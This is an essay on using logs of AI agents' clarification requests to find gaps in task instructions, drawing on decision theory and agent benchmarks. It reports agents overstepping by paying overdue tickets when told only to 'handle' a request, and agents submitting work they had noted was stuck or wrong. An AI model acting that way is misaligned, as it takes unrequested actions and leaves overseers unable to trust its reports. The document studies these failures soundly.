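# Clarification requests from AI agents as a sign of gaps in task specifications

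## What a clarification request is and what overseers could learn from a log of them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, calling tools such as a database or a file editor, mostly without a person watching. When something in its instructions is unclear, the agent can stop and ask a person what the instructions mean. This question, called a clarification request, helps the agent do that one task properly. A company that runs agents all day could also keep the questions and read them together to find which of its instructions have gaps. No published study appears to have tested the whole of this second process on working agents, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about its parts.

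A hypothetical company has twenty sales regions. Every Monday an agent writes a "top customers" report for each region from the same short template, but nobody has written down what "top" means. In a typical week, the agent stops in five of the twenty runs to ask whether to rank customers by revenue or by number of orders. In the other fifteen, it picks one and continues. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately incomplete tasks, uses nearly the same instruction as an example of what goes wrong.

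The requester is the regional manager who ordered the report and who answers the question. The overseer, here perhaps the head of sales operations, is responsible for many such tasks at once and reads the request log, which contains the questions from all the runs. A specification gap is information that the agent needs to do what the requester wanted but cannot find in the instructions or in the files, databases and tools it can access.

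*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats underspecification as a relation between a request and its context, so the same words can be sufficient in one setting and insufficient in another. If the company keeps a data dictionary that defines "top customer" as a ranking by net revenue, and the agent can open it, the template has no gap, however vague it looks. A question about "top" would then show only that the agent didn't check the dictionary. Shortening an instruction doesn't always create a gap either. When Pu and colleagues deleted phrases from complete tasks, they found that removing the age range from a request for users between 18 and 34 leaves a different task that an agent can do perfectly well.

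An agent makes a silent guess when it fills a gap with an assumption instead of asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents on incomplete queries into Ask, Assume and Unaware. Under Assume, the agent writes down its assumption and proceeds, while under Unaware it gives no sign of having noticed a problem. Both are silent guesses to an overseer, because neither adds an entry to the log. The difference may matter to the requester, since a manager who sees "ranked by revenue" at the top of a report has the chance to object. Some guesses leave no time to object. In an example from She and colleagues, a user told an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent paid overdue tickets.

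### How an agent asks, and what the log can hold

Agents usually ask for clarification by calling a tool. Pu and colleagues gave their agents one named ask_user, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one named AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how AskUserQuestion works. The model writes a question, a short header and a list of options, each with a description. The run pauses while the application shows the question to a person, and the call then returns the label of the option they chose or their own text. According to Anthropic, each call can include one to four questions, with two to four options each. For the sales report, the question might be "How should I rank customers?", with the options "Revenue" and "Order count". Logging the options and the answer is more useful than only counting requests, because the options show which interpretations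 the model offered and the answer shows which one the requester wanted.

The rest of the entry has to come from other sources. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how to export activity records from another of its agents. These records include the model, the duration, the approval decisions and an identifier that links every event that followed from one prompt. An overseer could use them to reconstruct a run, but couldn't tell from them alone that twenty prompts came from one template, so the company would have to record the template too. It would also be useful to record the step at which the question arose. In the tasks built for *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), many gaps come to light only after the agent has started exploring, and a question on the fortieth step may point to a database rather than to the wording of the request.

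A request for permission differs from a clarification request because the agent knows what the task requires but lacks the authority to do it, as when it asks whether it may delete some files. In Anthropic's software, both kinds of request pass through the same function, but an overseer can separate them by tool name. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count both kinds together in *AM-Bench*. They had a language model identify the requests in the records of each run, then audited its labels. This method also catches agents that end their turn with a question in plain text, which a log of tool calls alone would miss.

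An overseer who doesn't check whether an agent was able to ask questions could mistake an empty log for a sign that the specification was complete. If a developer gives Claude Code's underlying toolkit a restricted list of tools that leaves out AskUserQuestion, the agent cannot ask in this way. Subagents, which a main agent starts for part of a job, cannot use the tool either. There is also a timeout setting, off by default, that makes the agent continue without an answer after a set wait. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting for waiting for Claude Code responses* recommends it for long unattended sessions. The log then contains a question, no reply, and possibly a guess that nobody reviewed.

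### Repairing a run and repairing a specification

On Monday, five managers answer "revenue" and get correct reports. Suppose ten of the other fifteen runs guess revenue and five guess order count. Ten managers then get a correct report by luck, and five get a wrong one. The same thing happens the following Monday, because each answer fixed only one run and the template still reads "top customers".

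After eight weeks the log holds about forty questions on the same point. No single manager would have noticed the pattern, since each has seen the question about twice. The overseer can now add one line to the template: "Rank by net revenue over the past seven days." If the agents follow it, the questions stop, and so do the wrong guesses in runs where the agent didn't ask. The log is worth reading mainly because questions from a minority of runs can expose a fault that affects all of them.

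The answers matter as much as the questions. Forty replies of "revenue" mean that the template is missing a line that specifies revenue. If half the regions want order count instead, either the template needs a field for each manager to fill in, or the company has no agreed policy on who its top customers are, which the overseer cannot fix by rewording the template. If the same question also comes up in tasks for a discount campaign and a customer survey, the problem is a term that a whole class of tasks shares.

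The closest working example uses people's corrections instead of agents' questions. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected those in which the researcher rewrote the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Most of this information concerned the scope of the question (45% of the 176), precise terminology (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%), and some queries lacked more than one of these. Three people are a small sample, and a rewrite by the requester is better evidence of a gap than a question from an agent. Still, a fairly modest record was enough to sort the omissions into a few recurring types, and an overseer would hope to do the same with a log of clarification requests.

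### Kinds of gap

One way to classify gaps is by the part of the task they affect. Pu and colleagues identified four kinds by looking at how agents failed when information was missing.

| Kind of gap | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary," with no reader or length |
| Constraint | The rule, threshold or method to apply | "List top customers," by revenue or by count |
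| Input | Which file, system or data source to use | "Use the latest dataset," with several in storage |
| Context | Background knowledge or the meaning of local terms | "Send the report to the team," with several teams |

The sales report has a constraint gap under this scheme because the agent knows that it must produce a ranked list but lacks the rule for ranking. Huang and colleagues use the same words differently. They define a constraint as a limit on what the agent may do or access, place inputs under context, and would probably count the meaning of "top" as part of the goal. They found that agents made a request in only about 5% of runs with missing constraints, but this figure concerns unstated prohibitions, so overseers can't use it to estimate how often agents ask about an undefined threshold.

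The other classification concerns what is wrong with the information. Elfeki and colleagues divide their gaps into missing, ambiguous and contradictory, and give examples from database questions:

- Missing: a request to count "quick pit stops" when nothing sets a time limit for quick.
- Ambiguous: a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would draw up differently.
- Contradictory: a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern California ones.

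A gap can be classified under both schemes at once. For example, "top" in the sales template is an ambiguous constraint. The template might also omit the number of customers to list, which is a missing constraint, and it might exclude refunded orders while the finance guide it links to includes them, which is a contradictory constraint.

There is some reason to expect the log to capture some kinds of gap more often than others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When? (2026)* argues that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the instructions, whereas nothing in the instructions points to missing information, and a model can fill in a value without any sign that it did so. That seems right, but not all the measurements fit it. Huang and colleagues recorded more clarification requests when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. A missing goal is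 hard to overlook, so the amount of information missing may matter as much as the type of gap.

### Counting gaps and questions

Suppose an auditor with perfect knowledge reviews 100 of the company's runs, from all its templates, and each run has at most one gap and at most one question. The numbers are made up.

| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 12 | 28 (silent guesses) | 40 |
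| No gap | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The question rate, the share of runs in which the agent asks at least once, is 18%. Question precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, is 67% (12 of 18). Gap recall, the share of real gaps that the agent asks about, is 30% (12 of 40).

The overseer does not have this table. The log contains the 18 questions, and a person could read them and judge which ones were needed. The 28 silent guesses are among 82 runs that look alike in the log, so finding them requires another source of evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do? (2026)* tries one for software. Its experiments delete conditions from a task document and test whether a monitor can recover them from the code. One such condition, a rule for scoring unanswered questions, was enough to reverse a ranking of models.

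Overseers can learn very little from the question rate alone. Another company could also have 18 questions in 100 runs and 40 gaps, but with only 4 of the questions on real gaps, giving a precision of 22% and a recall of 10%. Similarly, in tests of *CLEAT (2026)*, a method for training agents when to ask, methods that asked about equally often on vague instructions could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed once the tests also included complete instructions.

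Real runs can have several gaps and several questions, so Elfeki and colleagues count those instead of runs. With *Q* for the questions an agent asks in a task and *B* for the gaps in it,

precision = |*Q*<sub>rel</sub>| / |*Q*| and recall = |*B*<sub>addr</sub>| / |*B*|,

where *Q*<sub>rel</sub> contains the questions that bear on at least one gap and *B*<sub>addr</sub> the gaps that at least one question resolves. In their example an agent faces five gaps, resolves four and asks 50 questions to do it. Recall is 80% and precision 8%. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which comes to 14.5%, so an agent cannot get a good score by asking about everything.

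### What would have to hold

A log of clarification requests can reveal a gap only if an agent notices it and asks about it. Agents often fail to notice gaps, and "Unaware" was the most common response among the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested. Agents that do notice a gap may still not ask about it. Elfeki and colleagues found runs in which a model wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

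Recall does not have to be high if a task repeats. If each of the twenty Monday runs had an independent one-in-four chance of asking about "top", the chance that none of them asked would be 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. For a task that runs once, that chance would be 75%. But independence is doubtful because the twenty runs share a model and a template. If the model always reads "top" as revenue, twenty runs are no more likely than one to produce a question, and the log would not show that the template is vague. All twenty reports would then use the same reading, so instead of five being wrong, either all would be right or all would be wrong.

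For the log to show gaps in specifications reliably, agents must also ask few questions about anything else. An overseer can read the questions and discard the unnecessary ones, though this takes time. Unnecessary questions are a bigger problem when they cluster, for example because a model asks for reassurance whenever a task involves money. Ranking templates by number of questions would then put invoice templates at the top of the list for rewriting, however clear their instructions were.

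A change of model can change how often an agent asks for clarification. If questions about "top" fall from five a week to none, somebody may have fixed the template, or the company may have switched to a model that guesses. Pu and colleagues found that one model asked in 81% of trials and another in none on the same set of incomplete coding tasks. The harness, the software that feeds the model its instructions and runs its tools, can also affect the count. In tests by Huang and colleagues, request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because agents in one harness asked far more than the rest. An overseer who wants to compare counts from before and after a switch would need to run both systems on the same tasks.

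## Theory: what a question or a silence implies about the task

Consider an agent that asks a question only to learn the answer, and never to please a manager or to look careful, as real agents might. Let *p* be the probability that its best guess about the requester's wishes is right, *L* the loss if the guess is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the delay and the manager's time. If the agent guesses, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses *c*. It therefore asks when

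(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*,

or in other words when its chance of error, 1 − *p*, is greater than *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong sales report carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty for a question is 1, the agent asks when its chance of error exceeds 10%. If the penalty is 3, it asks only above 30%. An agent that is 80% sure "top customers" means those with the most revenue would ask at the lower penalty and guess at the higher one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 therefore removes every gap with a chance of error between 10% and 30% from the log, even though nobody has improved the templates. The penalty could rise because managers start to complain about interruptions, or because a developer trains the model to ask less.

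How often the agent asks also depends on the loss from a mistake. If a wrong payment costs 100, the agent asks once the chance of error reaches 1%, so the payments templates will produce more questions than equally vague sales templates. An overseer who wants to fix the most expensive gaps first may not mind this, but it makes the log a poor guide to which department writes clearer instructions.

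Under this rule, if five of the twenty Monday runs ask and the rest guess, something must differ between the runs, such as the files for each region or the randomness in how the model generates text.

### Value of information

Answers don't always settle the matter. Decision theorists have a more general measure, the value of information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to agents' questions. The agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. *U*(θ, *a*) is how good action *a* would be if the user wanted θ. Acting at once is worth

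*V*(*b*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

If the agent asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, its belief changes to *b*<sub>*y*</sub>. The value of the question is the average improvement over the answers it might hear:

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*).

The agent picks the question with the highest value and asks it if that value exceeds *c*. If a correct report has a utility of 0, a wrong one has a utility of −*L*, and the answer removes all doubt, VoI(*q*) is (1 − *p*)*L*, as before. An answer that only raises the chance of a correct report from 80% to 90% is worth 1 rather than 2. If ranking by revenue and by order count would put the customers in the same order, the answer is worth nothing, and a rational agent will not ask, however vague the template is.

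Information that takes no time or effort to get never makes an ideal agent worse off on average, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and whose options don't change when it asks. So if asking took no time or effort, an ideal agent would ask about every gap it noticed that could change what it should do.

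To apply the formula, Dong and colleagues have a language model assign probabilities to the possible intents, simulate the answers to each candidate question and revise the probabilities after each answer. They tested the method on guessing an animal, worth 1 if correct, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With the same penalty per question in both, their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Across their tests, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

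Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide direct evidence that the penalty for asking affects how many questions an agent asks when the tasks stay the same. Their agent, built on a small Llama model, answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty grew steadily beyond it. The agent asked 1.9 questions per conversation when the limits were 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and 5.6 when both limits were four times as high. The score for correct answers rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

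When the simulated user could also correct a wrong answer afterwards, the agent asked less and relied on corrections instead, because a correction provides information too. In a company where managers routinely send reports back, a rational agent would leave fewer questions in the log, so the overseer would need to read the corrections as well.

Another approach values a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this expected information gain as the average drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The paper approximates it by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Information gain ignores whether the answer would change the result, so it can favour questions about details that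 don't matter. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their agent this objective, it asked up to nine questions per conversation, and its answers were still slightly worse than those of the version that used value of information. A log of such an agent's questions would include real gaps in the specification that aren't worth fixing.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a run and counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was missing, agents on one tool-use benchmark succeeded 40% of the time without help. An answer a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but an answer at 70% of the run made no difference. When the missing item was an input, such as which file to use, agents succeeded 46% of the time with an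 early answer but only 25% with a very late one, which was worse than the 33% with no answer. So an agent that notices late that it has misunderstood its goal may have little reason to say so.

Current models don't seem to follow the rule very closely. Gulati and colleagues ran each model through 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through a task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50% of the way through, by which point an answer about the goal had lost most of its value in the other experiment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, apparently because they used it to compose a better answer.

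### Three readings of a silence

An agent may ask no question because the task specification has no gap, because it failed to notice a gap, or because it noticed one and judged it not worth a question. In the made-up audit of 100 runs, silence lowered the probability of a gap only from 40% to 34%, while a question raised it to 67%.

An agent can be right to ignore a gap it notices in one run, even if the gap is worth fixing. Suppose the agent sees a 5% chance that revenue is the wrong ranking. If a wrong guess has a loss of 10 and asking has a loss of 1, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5, so the agent guesses. Over eight weeks the company has 160 such runs, and the expected loss adds up to 80. If one answer could serve all 160 runs, asking would be better at any chance of error above 1 in 1,600. The agent's rule omits this benefit because it covers only the current run. She et al. would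 classify the guess as misaligned, since nothing in the request or its context supports one reading over the other. The overseer can agree that the agent saved the manager's time and still want the missing line added to the template.

Some evidence suggests that models keep quiet about ambiguity they can recognise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the questions, the same models asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases. *CLAM* (2022) reported the same pattern in earlier models. But many of the ten models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that can find an ambiguity when told to look for one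 may not look when it is answering a question. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the silences came from a decision not to ask.

In the construction task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, human builders also mostly acted on ambiguous instructions without asking. One builder was told to do "the same thing", went ahead, and then found that a lot of the work had to be mirrored.

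An agent can also miss a gap because it lacks knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, while a model that knows only the later film has just one answer to give. The paper uses "world ambiguity" for the full set of valid answers and "model ambiguity" for the part available to a given model. Under its rule, a model should ask if it has two or more valid answers, answer if it has one and abstain if it has none.

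To estimate which answers a model can give, researchers had it list candidates, write a more specific question for each and answer those questions afresh. They kept a candidate if the model reliably returned to it. Larger models had more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set. A company that moves to a more knowledgeable model could therefore see more questions about the same templates, because the new model can identify readings that the old one could not. Under the asking rule, the old model set *p* at 1, so no reduction in the cost of asking would have led it to ask a question.

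### Two readings of a question

A question about how to rank customers may mean that the specification lacks a rule. But if the rule is in the data dictionary and the agent missed or misunderstood it, the overseer needs a better agent or a better search tool, and rewriting the template would do little good.

Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by decomposing uncertainty. They traditionally divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains however much the model learns, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) applies this division to language models by generating several clarified versions of an input and answering each one. If the answers differ between versions, the input was ambiguous. If the model remains unsure within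 a single clarified version, it lacks knowledge. Disagreement between versions identified ambiguous questions better than the model's total uncertainty did.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), however, argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty fits agents poorly. The uncertainty in a vague request looks irreducible, but it becomes reducible once the agent can ask about it. They also cite experiments outside language models in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated. They propose treating underspecification as its own category. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness of text generation. This randomness matters when reading a log because a single question in twenty runs may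 be partly due to chance.

A simpler method works on models available only through an outside provider. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instructs the agent to report two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, if the goal specifies everything, to 1, if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help complete the task as it understands it. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. An agent facing a clear but difficult task can therefore report low confidence without asking what the task means.

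Matsnev tested this on online shopping (WebShop) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), after removing details from half the tasks. Averaged over five models, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.46 on shopping, against 0.18 for agents that reported a single confidence score. On household tasks it was 0.68 against 0.39. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Shopping: precision | Shopping: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
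|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

Since half the tasks had a gap, an agent that asked at random would have a precision of about 50%. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's questions on household tasks pointed to a real gap, but on shopping tasks its precision was below 50%. One possible explanation is that ordinary shopping requests also leave choices open, so some questions counted as false alarms were reasonable. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall on household tasks fell from 48% to 4%, although DeepSeek's rose slightly.

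These scores measure how well the agents told incomplete tasks from complete ones, not whether each unnecessary question came from a lack of skill. Still, an overseer could store both numbers for every run, including the silent ones. A silent run with a request uncertainty of 0.4 would suggest that the agent saw a possible gap and didn't ask about it, which the overseer couldn't learn from a log of questions alone. With the extra instructions, average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

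### Assistance games

The asking rule assumes that the agent treats the requester's loss as its own. Assistance games build in this assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines them as games in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and which only the human can observe. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns from what the human does. Because its reward depends on θ, the assistant has a reason to ask about θ and to act on the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend the game to conversation, with requests, questions, answers and corrections as moves.

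In such a game, a question is good evidence about the task. It means that the agent finds at least two intentions plausible, that they call for different actions, and that the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking. If real agents worked this way, an overseer could read the log as a list of the gaps that seemed most worth closing.

This depends on the person knowing the answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the human knows the objective from the start. But a regional manager may never have decided what "top" means. The agent's question then points to a real gap that the manager can't fill. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) assumes even more, that the human can communicate the complete reward in a single turn, and describes its assumption about the human as simplistic.

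The person must also be available and reasonably reliable. If nobody is on duty at night, a question asked then is worth nothing, so the night runs will look better specified than the day runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who acts on a noisy version of their own preferences. With two possible readings, if the manager's answer is right with probability *r*, and *r* is greater than *p*, the question is worth (*r* − *p*)*L*. With *r* at 90%, a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, the agent asks only when its chance of error exceeds 20%, twice the threshold for a manager who is always right.

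The agent must also have the user's true intention among its hypotheses. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, so the assistant could consider them all. An agent that works in ordinary language can't list everything a user might want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model propose five intentions at a time in their question-answering tests. If none of the five involved ranking customers by order count, the calculation would give no value to asking about that ranking.

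Finally, the agent's probabilities have to be accurate. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions was higher than its actual success rate on all five benchmarks. If an agent is equally overconfident about what a request means, it will ask too rarely. Suppose it puts its chance of being right at 95% when the true figure is 80%. If a wrong guess means a loss of 10 and asking means a loss of 1, the agent expects to lose 0.5 by guessing, so it guesses. The real expected loss is 2, so it should have asked.

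## Experiments with deliberately incomplete tasks

A request log doesn't record when an agent guessed instead of asking, so an overseer can't use it to count the gaps that agents missed. Researchers can count missed gaps by removing part of a complete task or making part of it vague, then giving the agent a way to ask for what is missing. Because they created this planted gap, they know what the agent should ask and can see when it doesn't.

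### Planting gaps

*HIL-BENCH* has 300 tasks with 1,131 planted gaps, or nearly four per task. Half of the tasks are repairs to real software projects, and the other half require a database query in SQL. Trained annotators planted the gaps by editing the instructions, the code or the notes that explain the database. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions.

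Each gap the annotators created had to be realistic and have a single right answer that appeared nowhere in the material the agent could open. An agent that left the gap unfilled had to fail the task. The answer also had to be practically impossible to guess, so annotators could remove an exact timeout in milliseconds but not a standard port number such as 8080, which an experienced programmer would try first. Independent auditors then reviewed each task in five or six rounds. In automatic tests, reference models that couldn't ask questions had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time once it had all the missing information.

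The "top customers" template would fail these tests, because two thirds of the agents' guesses about it are right. *HIL-BENCH* covers gaps that ruin a task unless somebody fills them, and its results may not apply to gaps that agents often guess correctly.

Agents in these tests ask questions through a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps in that task. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. Elfeki and colleagues compared the tool's judgements with those of human annotators and found that its precision was 97% and its recall 91%.

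*LHAW* uses a language model to create gaps in complete tasks automatically. The model splits a task into pieces of information and rates each piece on whether a wrong value would make the task fail and whether an agent could work out the right value from the context. It then writes versions of the task without the most important pieces. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet's header cells to be sky blue and gives the colour code. The model can delete the colour, so that the task only says to change the background, or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

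Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each version several times and sorted the gaps by what happened:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end in different results.
- Benign: the attempts all reach the same successful result.

The published set has 285 incomplete tasks, all made by deletion. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. The sales template would be divergent, since some reports come out right and others wrong.

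Agents may handle deleted information better than vague wording. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 30% of the versions with a piece of information deleted, and on 19% of those with a vague phrase in its place. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion can leave a gap that they notice. This complicates the argument that ambiguity is easier to spot than missing information, because a text with two possible readings can still read as if nothing were wrong.

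### How many gaps agents ask about

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models that were among the strongest in early 2026. Their Ask-F1 score combines recall and precision.

| Model | Tasks | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 (as published) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | SQL | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 6.6 |
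| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 4.7 |

In software tasks, the agents missed more than 60% of the gaps with every model. An overseer would learn about roughly as many gaps from Claude's log as from GPT-5.4-Pro's, but would have to read more than twice as many questions, and about 70% of Claude's questions would match no planted gap. In SQL tasks, however, Claude had the highest precision of the four models, so an overseer who has measured a model's precision in one department can't assume it will hold in another.

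The precision figures may slightly understate what a human reader could learn from an agent's questions. For example, an agent might ask how to handle version numbers in general when the gap concerns only one part of a version number. The tool may reject the question as too broad, but a person who knows the project might still see what the instructions are missing.

Failing to notice the gaps greatly reduced the models' success. Given all the information, they solved 64–91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 2–38%.

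Elfeki and colleagues attribute the low recall in software to the models' knowledge of ordinary engineering practice, which gives them a plausible default for almost anything. Database tasks depend more on local definitions, so gaps are a little easier to recognise, but the models still made some bold guesses. When a task asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the model built its query on a column that, according to the notes, didn't exist in the live database. A log of clarification requests would not include either guess.

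Agents found most of the database gaps only by working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of them when it could inspect the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it could just read the task and ask questions. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instructions themselves. A large drop was to be expected, because the annotators had designed the gaps to surface during the work. But the result suggests that if a company tests a new template by showing an agent the text and asking whether anything is unclear, the agent might approve a template that it would question partway through the job.

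Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and still didn't ask. A language model sorted the failed runs by cause and put 40 of Claude's SQL runs, 20 without the ask_human tool and 20 with it, in a category for agents that pursue the wrong goal or make something up. In 45% of those 20 runs without the tool, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The runs with the tool matter more because Claude had someone to ask. In eight of those 20 (40%), it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong. Eight runs are few, but a company that stores its agents' reasoning could search it for admissions of a problem and find some gaps that never reached the request log.

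### The same gaps, different question rates

Pu and colleagues gave five models three kinds of incomplete tasks and recorded the share of runs in which each model asked for clarification at least once.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
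| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Within each column, every model faced the same gaps, so the differences in question rate come from the models. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro for office work would cut the rate from 87% to 18%. Differences along a row are harder to interpret because the tasks vary as well as the gaps. Sonnet asked questions in 79% of office runs and 11% of software runs, although all the tasks had something missing. An overseer who compared office staff and programmers by question rate would wrongly conclude that the programmers write much better instructions.

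These rates are probably higher than a company would see, because the instructions in every run told the agent that the task "may be missing critical information" and that it should use the question tool to get it.

Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions per model on seven office tasks, using the same hint, the same benchmark and three of the same models as in the table. The question rates were much lower, at 52% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with the table's 87%, 79% and 32%. The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ too much for either set to serve as a general question rate for these models. The two teams used different selections of tasks, and the software around the models may have differed too. Tasks that involved data analysis drew more questions than simple administrative ones.

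The comparison between models also depends on whether an overseer counts sessions or questions. Claude never asked more than one question in a session, while GPT-5.2 sometimes asked as many as five. As a result, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in a little over twice as many sessions as Claude but asked almost four times as many questions, 89 against 23. GPT-5.2 still completed a smaller share of its sessions, 3% against Claude's 11%, though the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that Claude asked better questions.

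Pu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent believes that its questions are a nuisance. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks 300 times under each of four descriptions of the user:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in partial score from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
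| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |

A note saying the user was very busy cut the number of questions by a third compared with no description, even though the gaps were the same. The asking rule predicts this drop when questions become more disruptive. If senior managers tell their agents not to bother them and junior managers don't, the seniors' templates will look better in the log because they lead to fewer questions, but their reports may be worse.

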